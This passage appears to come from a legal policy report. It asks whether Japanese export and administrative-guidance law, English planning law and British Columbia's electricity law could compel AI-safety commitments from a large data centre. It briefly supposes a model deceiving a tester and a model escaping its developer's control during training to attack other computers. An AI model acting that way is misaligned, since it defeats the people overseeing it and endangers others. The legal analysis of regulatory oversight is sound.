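A Tokyo District Court ruling from nine years before the bathhouse cases is probably the closest Japanese precedent for using an economic power to control a dangerous technology. Unlike the local and slightly embarrassing aim in the bathhouse cases, the aim in this case was one that ministers could defend in public.

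During the Cold War, Japan, the United States and thirteen other countries belonged to COCOM, a committee that agreed on which goods its members should not sell to communist states, in order to slow the growth of those states' military strength. COCOM was not based on a treaty. Its members made their agreements orally and kept them secret, and each government had to enforce them under its own law.

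Japan used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Act of 1949. Its purpose clause referred to the normal development of foreign trade, the balance of payments, a stable currency and the recovery of the national economy. Under Article 47, exports should be subject only to the minimum restrictions consistent with those purposes. An order under the Act allowed the trade minister to withhold approval when necessary to maintain the balance of payments and for the sound development of trade and the economy.

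In November 1968 the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export their exhibits. There were nearly 3,000 items according to a history of Japan's export controls by the Nomos Corporation, or about 1,000 according to the organisers in court. In January 1969 the ministry refused nineteen of them because they were on the COCOM list. Most were electronic products, which the organisers had expected to be the main attractions. The Beijing exhibition went ahead without them, but the organisers said the Chinese hosts were so angry that they cancelled the Shanghai exhibition. The organisers sued the state for one million yen for damage to their reputation.

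They argued that the ministry was using an economic power for a diplomatic and military aim. One of their examples was that a governor who licenses public baths may not refuse a licence in order to prevent crime. They also claimed that a finance minister had told a parliamentary committee the year before that the COCOM controls needed their own law.

The government replied that its reasons were economic. It argued that Japan had few natural resources and depended on trade, and that the other COCOM members, above all the United States, would retaliate if Japan broke its word to the group. They might stop selling Japan advanced technology, nearly 90 per cent of which came from the Western bloc, or shut out its exports, about 95 per cent of which went to non-communist countries. Loans and supplies of raw materials might suffer too. The government concluded that refusing nineteen exhibits was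 necessary for the sound development of the economy, and added that the law in any case left that judgment to the minister.

The court ruled on 8 July 1969 that the refusal was unlawful. It treated the freedom to export as part of the constitutional freedom to do business, and so read the minister's power narrowly. He could restrict exports only when this was "purely and directly" necessary for the economic aims in the order, for example to prevent a shortage at home or to keep order in the market. A restriction imposed for other reasons was outside the power even if it had indirect economic effects. The evidence showed that the ministry's actual reason was to comply with COCOM, whose aim was political. The judges accepted that Japan had joined COCOM partly for the sake of its trade with the United States, but this did not change the purpose of the controls.

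The judges did not rule on the government's foreign policy, because whether Japan should honour the COCOM agreement was a political question that a court could not decide. The government was free to seek a statute for honouring the agreement, but it could not restrict exports on that ground without one.

The organisers nevertheless lost. A claimant for damages under the State Redress Act has to show that an official acted intentionally or negligently, and the court found that the minister had done neither. His reading of the order was wrong, but it was the prevailing view within the government, ministers had acted on it for years, and no settled case law or scholarship contradicted it. The court dismissed the claim and ordered the organisers to pay the costs. (A ministry that repeated the mistake today would find it harder to plead that the law was unclear.)

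One serious objection to the court's reasoning is that it seems odd to make a minister responsible for trade ignore severe harm to trade because a diplomatic quarrel caused it. If the United States had closed its market to Japanese goods in retaliation, the damage would have been economic. The organisers disputed that retaliation was likely, but the court never decided the point, because on its reading of the order even a real risk would not have helped the government. The best defence of the court is that nearly every foreign policy has economic consequences, so the government's argument would have turned a limited power over trade into a general power to conduct foreign policy through export licences.

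A similar argument would arise over the 300 MW data centre. An official with a power to protect the economy or the electricity supply could say that an uncontrolled AI model might one day wreck either. Under the 1969 reasoning, that harm would be too indirect to justify a refusal. If the official found that the data centre itself would overload the local grid, that harm would be direct enough. The 1969 ruling is from a district court and does not bind other judges. A court today might accept a less direct connection than "purely and directly" suggests, particularly under a statute with a wider purpose clause.

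### The export controls after the ruling

The ministry went on enforcing the COCOM list under the same Act. The Nomos Corporation calls the ruling "almost irrelevant" in the long term, because exporters rarely questioned the ministry's decisions. The state had won the case, so it had nothing to appeal, and no higher court reviewed the Tokyo court's ruling.

Some criminal defendants tried to raise the point. The Supreme Court (1975) rejected an appeal by a man convicted of exporting goods without approval. He had argued that the COCOM controls breached his constitutional freedom to do business. The court said it did not have to rule on the controls because the COCOM list had nothing to do with the goods in his case.

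Parliament acted in two stages. *Developments in 1988*, a Waseda University law journal's review of the year's judgments, explains that a 1980 amendment added "security clauses" to the Act, covering capital transactions and services such as the supply of technology. The article on exports of goods, the one at issue in 1969, still did not mention security.

Between 1982 and 1983 the Toshiba Machine Company sold the Soviet Union four advanced milling machines for making ships' propellers, after telling the ministry they were a simpler model. The Americans said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. The time limit for prosecuting those sales had passed, so prosecutors relied on a later shipment of twelve cutter heads and some software. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court fined the company two million yen and gave two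 employees suspended prison sentences.

The software fell under the 1980 clauses, but the cutter heads were goods, and the court convicted the defendants over those too without asking whether the Act could support a strategic control. The defence apparently never pressed the question. *Developments in 1988* reports a suggestion that the company's lawyers did not want to provoke the United States any further. The convictions are therefore weak evidence of whether the 1969 court was right.

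By then Parliament had changed the law. A 1987 amendment required exporters to get permission to send specified goods to specified places if the export might obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security", and used similar words for technology. It also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. The judges had told the government to make such a change eighteen years earlier, but American anger seems to have had more to do with it than their ruling did. The same Act now also provides for screening foreign investment.

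The amendment shows that such a repair can take little drafting. Parliament had to name the aim and connect it to a licence that officials were already issuing, but it did not need to create a new export regime.

### Administrative guidance

Instead of using a legal power, Japanese officials often ask a company to do something, such as cut its production or talk to its neighbours, and the company usually agrees. Such guidance needs no statutory basis, because officials typically need one only when they impose duties or restrict rights. *An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law* (Okitsu, 2025) calls this rule the reservation of statute. But the official who asks often also decides the company's applications, and a company that will need many more permits may not feel free to refuse. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from compulsion in two disputes about blocks of flats.

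In the Shinagawa case, a developer applied in 1972 for confirmation that a planned block in Tokyo met the building rules. Neighbours objected, and officials asked the developer to negotiate with them, withholding the confirmation in the meantime. The developer held a series of meetings, then lost patience and filed a formal complaint about the delay in March 1973. The officials still withheld the confirmation for another month, until the developer had paid the neighbours a settlement.

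The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials may hold back a decision for a reasonable time while an applicant is voluntarily cooperating with their guidance. Once the applicant has sincerely and clearly said that it will not cooperate, they must decide the application. They may wait longer only if the public need for the guidance so outweighs the applicant's loss that the refusal to cooperate would offend ordinary ideas of justice. The court found no such imbalance in Shinagawa, and the developer recovered damages for the last month of the delay.

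An earlier case suggests what may justify a delay. Tsuji describes how Nakano, another Tokyo ward, delayed permission for large vehicles to use the road to a building site because local residents opposed the construction. The Supreme Court ruled for the ward in 1982 because officials feared violence between the residents and the builders. The danger was immediate and would have arisen on the road that the permit covered.

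The second dispute about flats arose in Musashino, a city in western Tokyo whose population had grown too fast for its schools to keep up. In the 1970s the city adopted guidelines asking developers to get neighbours' consent and contribute to the cost of new schools. The guidelines had no legal force, but the city warned in them that it might refuse to supply water to a developer that ignored them. When one construction company ignored them, the mayor refused to accept its applications for water.

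The Waterworks Act makes it a crime for a supplier to refuse water without a legitimate reason. Prosecutors charged the mayor, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and fine. The company had made clear it would not follow the guidelines, and the court held that wanting to enforce them was not a legitimate reason to withhold water, even though the mayor was trying to help a city with crowded schools. But ten years later the court allowed a town in Fukuoka to refuse water to a block of more than 400 flats because its supply was running short.

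Another developer had paid Musashino's contribution under protest and later sued. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had in effect forced him to pay, even though it had not threatened him individually, because everyone knew what it had done to the company that refused.

Parliament put similar limits into the Japanese Administrative Procedure Act of November 1993. Under Article 32, guidance must stay within the agency's responsibilities and depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials must not penalise anyone for declining. Under Article 34, if an agency holds a licensing power but cannot use it in the circumstances, or does not intend to, its officials must not make a point of mentioning the power so that the company feels compelled to comply. The Act's rules on guidance do not apply to prefectures and cities, but most of these have similar ordinances.

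### Asking a data-centre operator for commitments

The operator of the 300 MW data centre files an application with a licensing authority, and an official asks whether the operator would let outside experts test its models. If AI safety falls within the authority's responsibilities, the official is entitled to ask. This is easier to show for a ministry with a role under the AI Promotion Act than for an office that checks building plans. If the operator is willing to talk, the authority can probably pause the application briefly during the talks.

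If the operator then writes that it will not accept testing, the authority has to process the application. The government might invoke the exception in the Shinagawa case and argue that no responsible company would refuse to have such a powerful technology tested. This is its best argument for a delay, because the public interest at stake could be far greater than some neighbours' loss of sunlight. But a judge would want to know why the danger was pressing before the data centre existed. The exception also only excuses a delay and does not turn the request for testing into a condition for approval.

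Article 34 would prohibit the official from hinting that the authority could review the permits for the backup generators if the authority had no intention of doing so. The article does not cover a threat that the authority is able and willing to carry out. In that case the operator would have to rely on Article 32, or wait for the authority to act and then argue that it had used the power for an improper purpose.

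The authority could also refuse the application. It would have to give reasons, and under the Administrative Procedure Act it should already have published its criteria for such applications. If AI safety is not among them, a refusal on that ground will be hard to defend. The operator would argue that the authority was using a building or electricity law for another aim, as the trade ministry had done with an economic law. If the authority gave a different reason, the operator would look for evidence of the main motive, as the bathhouse company did, and a record of many requests for AI testing would help its case.

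Like a Canadian regulation, a ministerial ordinance covering all large data centres would have to stay within the statute that authorises it, although courts give ministries some discretion. Tsuji describes a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that let collectors register Japanese swords as works of art but not Western sabres. In 2002, however, the court struck down a rule that denied a child-rearing allowance to some children of unmarried mothers. The ruling most like the AI example came in 2013, when the court held that the health ministry had no authority to ban online sales of many non-prescription medicines. The ban severely restricted the freedom to do business, and neither the wording of the pharmaceuticals law nor its history clearly showed that Parliament had meant to authorise it. An ordinance about the behaviour of AI models, made under a law that does not mention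 them, would have the same problem.

Operators may still choose to sign agreements with cities. Since the 1960s, Japanese cities have made pollution-control agreements with factories on terms stricter than the law requires. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that such an agreement could not bind a waste company to a closing date that the waste statute did not impose. A city and a data-centre operator could try to make a similar agreement on model testing or incident reporting. It would be most useful to the city if the operator signed after receiving its permits, because the operator could not then easily claim, as the developer in Musashino did, that it had no choice.

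## Planning decisions used to secure AI-safety commitments

Building a data centre in England requires planning consent, so this is one of the first approvals the company in the 300 MW example would need. (Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own planning systems.) English planning law exists to control how people use and develop land, and the courts have long stopped officials from using it to obtain other things, even things everyone agrees are good.

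### Councils, ministers and the national route

Local councils make most planning decisions under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. Section 70 lets them refuse permission, or grant it with "such conditions as they think fit". A company can appeal against the decision to the minister responsible for planning. An inspector usually decides the appeal on the minister's behalf, but the minister can take it over. The minister can also call in an application and decide it instead of the council. Ministers do this sparingly, for example when a development could have effects far beyond its neighbourhood or raises a question of national security.

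A minister who feared a frontier model could therefore take the planning decision away from a council that wanted the jobs. But she would have no more grounds for refusing than the council had, because the same Act limits them both.

Until January 2026, data-centre developers had to apply to the council whatever the size of their project, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. New regulations then let them use the Planning Act 2008 process for nationally significant infrastructure, such as power stations and airports. To use this process, a developer asks the minister for a direction, and according to Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime*, the minister must be satisfied that the project is nationally significant. If the minister gives the direction, the Planning Inspectorate examines the application and the minister decides it. On 2 December 2026 the minister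 made a direction for a data-centre campus near King's Lynn, published in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026). The direction only determines who will decide the application, so the developer still has no permission to build.

The government is also preparing a national policy statement to guide decisions on this route. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for comment until 8 January 2027, and a committee of MPs began examining it on 4 December. The draft would put data centres whose computing equipment draws 100 MW or more on the national route, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). The 300 MW site would therefore probably qualify. For now, developers can choose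 whether to opt in, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs.

### The wind turbine and the community fund

Decision-makers under the 1990 Act must have regard to the local development plan and to "any other material considerations". "Material" here means relevant. The Act does not define the term, but in Stringer (1970), a judge said that any consideration relating to the use and development of land could qualify. The minister in that case had refused permission for houses near the Jodrell Bank observatory because they would interfere with its radio telescope. The interference related to the use of land because it would have made the observatory's site less useful for its purpose, and the refusal stood.

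Courts decide for themselves whether a consideration is material, but they leave its weight almost entirely to the council or minister. A company objecting to an AI-safety condition would therefore try to show that AI safety was not a material consideration, because it would have little chance of persuading a judge that the council or minister had given AI safety too much weight.

The leading modern case on relevance is *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (UK Supreme Court, 2019). Resilient wanted to build a wind turbine on a farm in Gloucestershire. A community benefit society would run it and donate part of the proceeds to a local fund every year for 25 years. The council counted the donation in the scheme's favour and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, made it a condition of the permission. Mr Wright challenged the decision and won in all three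 courts.

Lord Sales, with the other four judges agreeing, applied three tests that the House of Lords had set out in 1980, in a dispute between Newbury's council and the government over two aircraft hangars. A planning condition must serve a planning purpose and no ulterior one. It must fairly and reasonably relate to the development, and it must not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it. The donation failed the first two tests because it would not change how anyone used the land. Planning permission cannot be bought, even with money that would benefit the whole neighbourhood. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* describes the donation as "a general inducement to the Council".

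The fund in Wright would have paid for useful things, and the council openly wanted it, but the challenge did not depend on showing that the fund was a bad idea. Resilient had also offered the money freely. This matters for the AI example because a government might hope to avoid a legal challenge by waiting for the company to volunteer its commitments. Under Wright, an official who granted permission because of a volunteered promise would still have relied on an immaterial consideration if the promise had nothing to do with the use of the land. A neighbour who disliked the data centre could then challenge the permission, even if the company and the council were both happy with the bargain.

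The government could fairly reply that the donation had no connection with how the turbine worked, whereas AI-safety commitments concern what the company will do inside the building. Whether that difference is enough depends on the commitment.

### Fire, water and model testing

Several worries about the 300 MW site are ordinary planning matters. A data centre may hold large numbers of batteries and tanks of diesel for its backup generators, and a fire could send smoke over nearby homes. Valuable equipment may attract thieves or saboteurs, so officials can ask about fences, lighting and guarded gates. The demand for power may require a substation and pylons, and cooling may reduce the water available to the town. Officials can refuse permission or impose conditions on any of these grounds, because each affects the surrounding land or the services its occupiers share.

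Outside testing has no obvious effect on land use. If experts spend a month testing a model for dangerous abilities, the data centre's height and noise do not change. The experts may never visit it, since they can test the model over the internet. Incident reporting has even less to do with land, because it consists of the company telling the government what has gone wrong. A planning officer would see very little difference between this data centre and a neighbouring one that stores photographs.

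A promise to shut down a model on order is somewhat closer to an ordinary planning condition. Planning conditions often limit working hours, for instance by stopping a quarry from operating at night, and fire safety might justify requiring the operator to have a switch that cuts the power quickly. If officials wanted the switch so that they could stop a model, a court would apply the tests for mixed purposes. The company would have a stronger case if the fire service had never asked for a switch.

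Planning control is also poorly timed for securing AI-safety commitments. An owner normally needs fresh permission only for new building work or a material change in how the land is used. A company could build a data centre for ordinary cloud services and later fill it with chips for training frontier models. It might well need no further permission unless the change brought more noise, traffic or other effects relevant to planning. The council could try to prevent the switch with a condition banning frontier training, but the condition would have to pass the Newbury tests.

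Even a condition that passed these tests would be awkward to enforce. Government policy says that planning conditions should be precise and enforceable, and the council is normally responsible for enforcing them. Its planning officers can measure the noise from a cooling fan, but a condition about reporting AI safety incidents would require them to judge whether a company had told the government promptly enough that its model had deceived a tester.

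### A dangerous model as a hazard of the site

The government could make a better argument from how the planning system treats dangerous sites. Planning officials routinely deal with such sites, and a company needs special consent to keep large amounts of some hazardous substances on its land. The government could argue that if a council may refuse a chemical works because the works could poison people, it may also refuse a building where a company makes software that could break into hospital computers or help someone produce a nerve agent.

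A chemical works or gas depot endangers its neighbours, so safety inspectors can map the area at risk and advise against building homes inside it. They cannot do the same for a harmful AI model in a data centre, because the model could do as much damage to people on the other side of the world as to those across the road.

This answer is incomplete, since planning law does consider some harms that have no particular location. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and officials routinely take it into account. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further in Finch, a dispute over oil wells in Surrey. It held, by three to two, that the council's environmental assessment should have covered the emissions from burning the oil, although motorists and others would burn it far from the wells. The case concerned the rules on environmental impact assessment, a study of likely significant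 effects that some projects need before they can get permission. A government lawyer could still use it to argue that a harm may count as an effect of a development even if it happens after the product has left the site.

But the majority in Finch relied on the fact that somebody would almost inevitably burn the oil. It contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into so many things that nobody assessing a steelworks could sensibly estimate the emissions from all of them. A frontier model resembles steel in this respect. Before the model harms anyone, its developer usually has to finish it, decide to release it and choose its safeguards, and then a user has to misuse it.

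The argument is more persuasive if the fear is that a model will act by itself during training, for instance by escaping the company's control and attacking other computers. That would be more like an industrial accident, because fewer human decisions would come between the use of the land and the damage. The government would need evidence that this could happen at that site. Planning decisions can take account of unlikely disasters, so uncertainty alone would not defeat the argument.

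A court would probably still reject this argument, mainly because it would extend planning control too far. If planning covered every harm that could follow from work done in a building, a council could refuse permission for a printing works because of what its books might persuade people to do. Wright also suggests a narrow reading of the Act's purpose, tied to the land. No English court has decided this question in a case about AI.

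### Public fear and other regulators

Residents might oppose the data centre because they fear AI, whatever the experts say, and planning law gives such fears some weight. In *Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1994), the council had refused permission for a clinical waste incinerator. Local people feared that its emissions, including toxic dioxins, would harm their health. The minister allowed the incinerator on appeal, against his inspector's advice, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

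Lord Justice Glidewell accepted that public concern was a material consideration, but said that unjustified concern could not be conclusive, because otherwise very little industry would ever get permission. Three years later, in a case about a chemical waste plant in Newport, the Court of Appeal went slightly further. It held that a genuine fear might, in rare cases, justify a refusal even without scientific support.

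Both cases involved people who lived near a plant and feared what would come out of it. Another 1997 decision applied similar reasoning to a bail hostel in the West Midlands whose residents had disturbed the neighbours. The neighbours' fear counted because it had a factual basis and arose from how the hostel used its land. Someone living beside the 300 MW site who feared that extremists would attack it could make the same kind of objection. But a neighbour who feared that a model trained there would take over the world would have no more reason to worry than people elsewhere, and could not so easily describe the fear as an effect on the neighbourhood.

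Gateshead is better known for its ruling on what planners should do when another regulator also controls the danger. The incinerator needed authorisation from the national pollution inspectorate as well as planning permission. The council complained that once the plant had permission, the inspectorate would feel unable to stop it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that air pollution was relevant to both decisions, but that the minister could grant permission and leave the inspectorate to control the emissions, or to refuse authorisation if it found them unacceptable. Under national planning policy, councils should now assume that pollution regulators will do their jobs properly.

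Planners could not leave AI safety to a regulator, because none in Britain can prevent the release of a dangerous model. That gap does not make AI safety a planning matter, and a government that argued planning must fill it would be reversing the reasoning in Gateshead. The minister there could consider air pollution because smoke from a chimney affects the land around it, and only then did he have to decide how much to leave to the inspectorate. If AI safety were already a planning matter, the lack of a regulator would be a good reason to give it more weight.

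### What a minister can do by policy

Ministers influence planning mostly through policy. Clark and colleagues report that the National Planning Policy Framework, which sets out the government's general planning policy for England, now requires councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. It can do so because the need for a kind of building was already a planning matter. A minister could similarly tell councils to be stricter about fire precautions.

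Making a new subject a material consideration is much harder. In Wright, the council and Resilient asked the court to update its idea of a material consideration because government policy had come to favour community energy schemes. Lord Sales refused, because the Act had not changed and a minister's policy could not make an irrelevant matter relevant. Parliament can add new considerations by amending the Act, as it did when it added the Welsh language and certain local finance considerations to section 70.

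A national policy statement has more legal force than the Framework. Once the minister has formally adopted one, the Planning Act 2008 generally requires her to decide applications in accordance with it. The Act also lets her consider other matters that she "thinks are both important and relevant", which seems wider than the test in the 1990 Act. Government lawyers would surely rely on both points, and the case for considering AI safety is somewhat better under the 2008 Act than before a council. It might be strongest if the statement covered how securely a site must protect its models from theft, since that affects the building's design.

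Using the statement to require outside testing would be much harder. The minister's power to adopt a statement comes from the same Act, which allows her to set national policy about kinds of development, and the Padfield principle applies to that power too. MPs can examine a draft statement and object to it, but their approval does not amend the Act. A company could challenge the finished statement in court, normally within six weeks. EconoTimes lists only conventional topics, such as energy, water and benefits to local communities, for the committee now examining the draft.

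### Changing the terms after permission

A government might also seek AI-safety commitments after the company has received planning permission. The Supreme Court's decision in *C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* (UK Supreme Court, 2025) largely prevents this. Lord Sales again wrote the unanimous judgment.

In 2015 a Somerset council granted the builder C G Fry outline permission for 650 homes near Wellington. Outline permission approves a development in principle and leaves some details for later approval. In 2020, when the builder was ready to start on a phase of 190 homes, the government's nature adviser warned that phosphates in waste water were damaging protected wetlands downstream. Under national policy, these wetlands were supposed to have the same protection as sites covered by the habitats regulations. The council refused to approve the remaining details, such as drainage,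 trees and footpaths, until somebody had assessed the effect on the wetlands. An inspector and two lower courts agreed with the council.

The Supreme Court held that planning permission gives the developer a legal right to build on the terms stated in it, and that policy cannot take that right away. The wetlands could have been a material consideration when the council first decided whether to grant permission, but after that the council could use each condition only for the subject of that condition. Lord Sales said, for example, that a condition requiring approval of a scheme for protecting trees would not let a council reject "a perfectly acceptable tree protection scheme" to further some other aim. If the habitats regulations themselves had covered these wetlands, the developer would have needed an assessment even at this late stage, because the regulations, unlike policy, have the force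 of law.

The same reasoning would protect the operator of the 300 MW data centre. If a council had reserved the landscaping for later approval, it could not withhold that approval until the operator let outsiders test its models, even if a minister had just issued a policy asking councils to do so. The council could consider new policy on the subject of a condition. For example, if the permission required the council to approve a security plan, it could consider new government advice on keeping intruders out of data centres.

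A planning authority can revoke or modify a permission, but it normally has to pay compensation, which could be very large for a partly built 300 MW data centre. In a 2012 case about student flats near a gas depot in Wolverhampton, the Supreme Court held that a council may take this cost into account when deciding whether to revoke a permission.

### Data centres in court

Campaigners have used C G Fry to challenge the approval of a data centre. Buckinghamshire's council had twice refused permission for one at Iver, west of London, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible, approved a 90 MW scheme there without an environmental impact assessment. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, and the charity Global Action Plan asked the High Court to overturn her decision.

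Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* explains why the government conceded. Officials had decided that no assessment was necessary partly because the developer's documents promised measures to limit the harm, including joining an industry pact on low-carbon energy. But the permission did not secure all of these promises. The government first told the court that it could secure them later, when approving the details, but accepted after C G Fry that it could not. In January 2026 its lawyers wrote that the permission should be quashed. The developer continued to contest the claim, and the court allowed it to proceed, as Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) reports. In March Gowling WLG still expected the court to quash the permission by consent.

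The concession makes it harder to obtain AI-safety commitments informally through planning. If the company mentions outside testing only in its application, the council may be unable to hold it to that promise later, but a promise written into the permission has to satisfy the tests in Wright from the start.

In December 2026, the same two groups brought another challenge, to Central Bedfordshire Council's approval of an Amazon data centre near Houghton Regis. McGregor (2026) writes for Foxglove in *NEW CASE* that the council had no reliable information about how much power and water the site would use or how much carbon it would emit, and did not require an environmental impact assessment.

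Both claims concern matters that planners may clearly consider and, according to the campaigners, failed to consider properly. Neither concerns whether a planning authority may consider what the computers produce. The Iver claim did include the question of whether officials had to assess emissions from running the computers as well as from the rest of the building, but the government made no admission on that point. Even a ruling for the campaigners would extend the assessment only to the electricity the computers use.

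### Promises outside the planning decision

Ministers are meanwhile using offers of extra government help to ask developers for more than planning law would allow. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on the same day as the draft policy statement, sets five tests that "strategic" data centres must meet to receive this help. One is to agree a plan for substantial investment in local priorities, such as parks and town centres, beyond what the planning system already requires. This investment resembles the community fund in Wright, and a council that granted permission because of it could lose in court for the same reason.

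The Covenant reduces that risk by rewarding developers that pass its tests with government support, above all quicker connections to the electricity grid, rather than a promise of planning permission. None of the five tests requires a company to let outsiders examine its models. The closest is the security test, which includes working with the National Cyber Security Centre and sharing relevant information with the government, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). Ministers could add an AI-safety test in a few sentences, but electricity law would determine whether they could give or withhold a grid connection because of it.

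## Electricity supply and grid access used to steer AI data centres

A data centre with planning permission still needs electricity. The 300 MW site would have to join a queue for a grid connection, and there is often too little capacity for everyone in the queue. Officials rationing power could make AI safety one of their reasons for choosing who goes first, which gives a government an opportunity that planning law does not.

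No court appears to have ruled on the use of electricity supply or grid access to steer AI data centres. The closest dispute comes from British Columbia, where the provincial cabinet stopped new cryptocurrency mines from connecting to the grid and won in court. The cabinet has since obtained a much wider power that mentions AI by name.

### Two 150 MW sites

Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night to solve mathematical problems that validate transactions, and receive new currency in return. In April 2022 Conifex Timber, a forestry company that also produces power, asked BC Hydro to connect two proposed cryptocurrency-mining sites at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek. Each would draw 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW, the same as the data centre in the example. The province owns BC Hydro, which supplies about 95 per cent of British Columbia's electricity.

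A utility with a monopoly usually cannot choose its customers. Under what Canadian lawyers call the "regulatory compact", the utility gets exclusive rights to an area and must in return serve everybody there on fair terms. British Columbia's Utilities Commission Act puts much of this into law. It requires service "without undue discrimination" and empowers an expert regulator, the Utilities Commission, to supervise rates and decide when to excuse a utility from its duty to serve.

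In 2021 BC Hydro forecast a surplus of power until about 2031, but it had not allowed for cryptocurrency miners. It later estimated that the mines seeking connections would use 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough to supply 1.5 million homes, when it served about 2 million.

On 21 December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet ordered the province's utilities commission to suspend BC Hydro's duty to connect new cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. The commission had ten days to comply and did so in seven, without holding a hearing. The order named four large projects, including both of Conifex's, and BC Hydro removed those two from its queue. The cabinet relied on section 3 of the Utilities Commission Act, which lets it direct the commission to use any of the commission's powers. Section 3 does not mention cryptocurrency or list the reasons for which the cabinet may give a direction.

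Conifex lost in the province's Supreme Court in February 2024 and again in the Court of Appeal in March 2025, where Justice Riley (2025) gave the unanimous reasons in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*. By then the pause had expired. Conifex now wanted to offer the computers to AI companies, and it said this would not change its requests for power. The judges still agreed to decide the case, because a ruling that the order was unlawful might have helped Conifex recover its places in the queue.

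### Water for a distillery and power for ships

Conifex argued that the cabinet could direct the commission to do only what was within the commission's powers, which did not include approving undue discrimination. The company said BC Hydro would have served other industrial customers and had refused the mines only because of what they would use the electricity for.

Several earlier cases supported Conifex, most of them about water. In 1893 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Toronto for denying federal buildings a discount on their water, and in 1907 it ruled against Hamilton for charging distilleries more for water than other customers. In 1951 an Ontario court struck down by-laws that cut off a Cornwall rendering plant's water over public complaints about its fumes. The statute allowed the city to cut off water only for unpaid water bills. In 1972 a British Columbia judge held that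 BC Hydro could not demand deposits from customers on the ground that their finances looked weak.

The Cornwall case is the closest of these to the AI example. The fumes may well have been a nuisance, but they had nothing to do with water. The city used the water supply because it happened to control it, much as Musashino's mayor did when he refused water to a builder who ignored the city's guidelines.

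The Court of Appeal held that these cases, none of which it said was wrong, do not stop a utility from treating customers differently if they use electricity differently and this affects costs. BC Hydro's deposits failed that test because they depended on a customer's personal finances. The commission had made a similar distinction in its own decisions. In 2015 it approved a special rate for ships that plug in at the dock, as a class of customer with distinctive features. In 2017 it refused a special rate for poor households because low income is a personal characteristic, not a way of using electricity.

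The mines passed the test easily. At 95 per cent utilisation, Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. That was more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site, and almost half the projected output of Site C, a dam then under construction at a cost of about $16 billion.

Conifex reasonably replied that it was hard to see how the mines could cost anyone else money, because under BC Hydro's existing terms a new industrial customer paid the extra costs of its own connection and received power only if BC Hydro could supply it. The court thought Conifex was assuming an unlimited supply of electricity. If the mines used up the surplus, BC Hydro might have to spend more than planned on new capacity, which could raise everyone's rates. The cabinet could therefore reasonably conclude that the pause was not unduly discriminatory.

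### The cabinet's wider energy policy

The court also upheld the order on a broader ground, sufficient by itself. The commission is a technical regulator and must decide cases on the factors in its Act. The cabinet is responsible for energy policy, and section 3 lets it impose that policy on the commission. Even if the commission could not have approved the pause on its own, the cabinet could order the pause "for any number of policy reasons", provided the order did not conflict with the wider objectives of the Act.

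Conifex argued that the Act's main objective was to protect customers from unfair treatment. The court thought the cabinet could reasonably read the Act more broadly, as intended to meet the public's present and future energy needs safely, reliably and justly, in line with government policy on how people produce, save and use energy. The judges noted how often the Act requires the commission to consider the public interest, for example when a utility submits its long-term plans.

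This reasoning is slightly circular. If one purpose of an Act is to carry out government policy, a court that compares a government order with the Act's purpose will rarely find a conflict. But the court was talking about energy policy, and there was evidence that the cabinet had wanted time to study how supplying the miners would affect the province's electricity.

Conifex also complained that the commission had not held the hearing that the Act normally requires before the commission excuses a utility from its duty to serve. The court rejected this complaint because the commission must obey a section 3 direction despite nearly all the Act's other provisions. It added that a hearing would have served no purpose because the commission had no choice about the result.

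The first judge upheld the pause but said that a "complete moratorium" on electricity for miners would require "legislative change". The Court of Appeal recorded this opinion in a footnote and did not rule on it. The judge's view seems right, because a pause that gives the government time to think is easier to reconcile with the duty to serve everyone than a measure that ends the duty for a whole industry.

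### Using the general power for AI safety

Suppose the cabinet had instead directed the commission to excuse BC Hydro from connecting any frontier data centre whose owner would not let outsiders test its models.

The government could not cite electricity consumption to justify connecting only the companies that sign AI-safety commitments, because training a model takes the same amount of power whether or not anyone tests it. It could show that frontier data centres have unusual patterns of demand. Thousands of chips may start and stop work together, so a site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. That might justify special terms for all such sites, such as a requirement to install batteries that smooth out the swings, but it would not justify refusing to connect companies that have not signed the commitments.

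The government would do better to argue that choosing how to use scarce electricity is itself energy policy, so the cabinet may decline to supply it for something dangerous. The court's account of the Act's purpose included government policy on energy consumption, and judges presume that a regulation is valid. But the same argument would let a cabinet withhold power from any business whose product it disliked, and it is hard to reconcile with the Cornwall ruling. Under Auer, a company challenging the direction would have to show that the Act cannot reasonably be read the way the government reads it. The company would probably succeed unless the government could link the testing to a danger to the electricity system. If the direction had no end date, the company could also rely on the first judge's remark about a complete moratorium.

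### A statute that names AI

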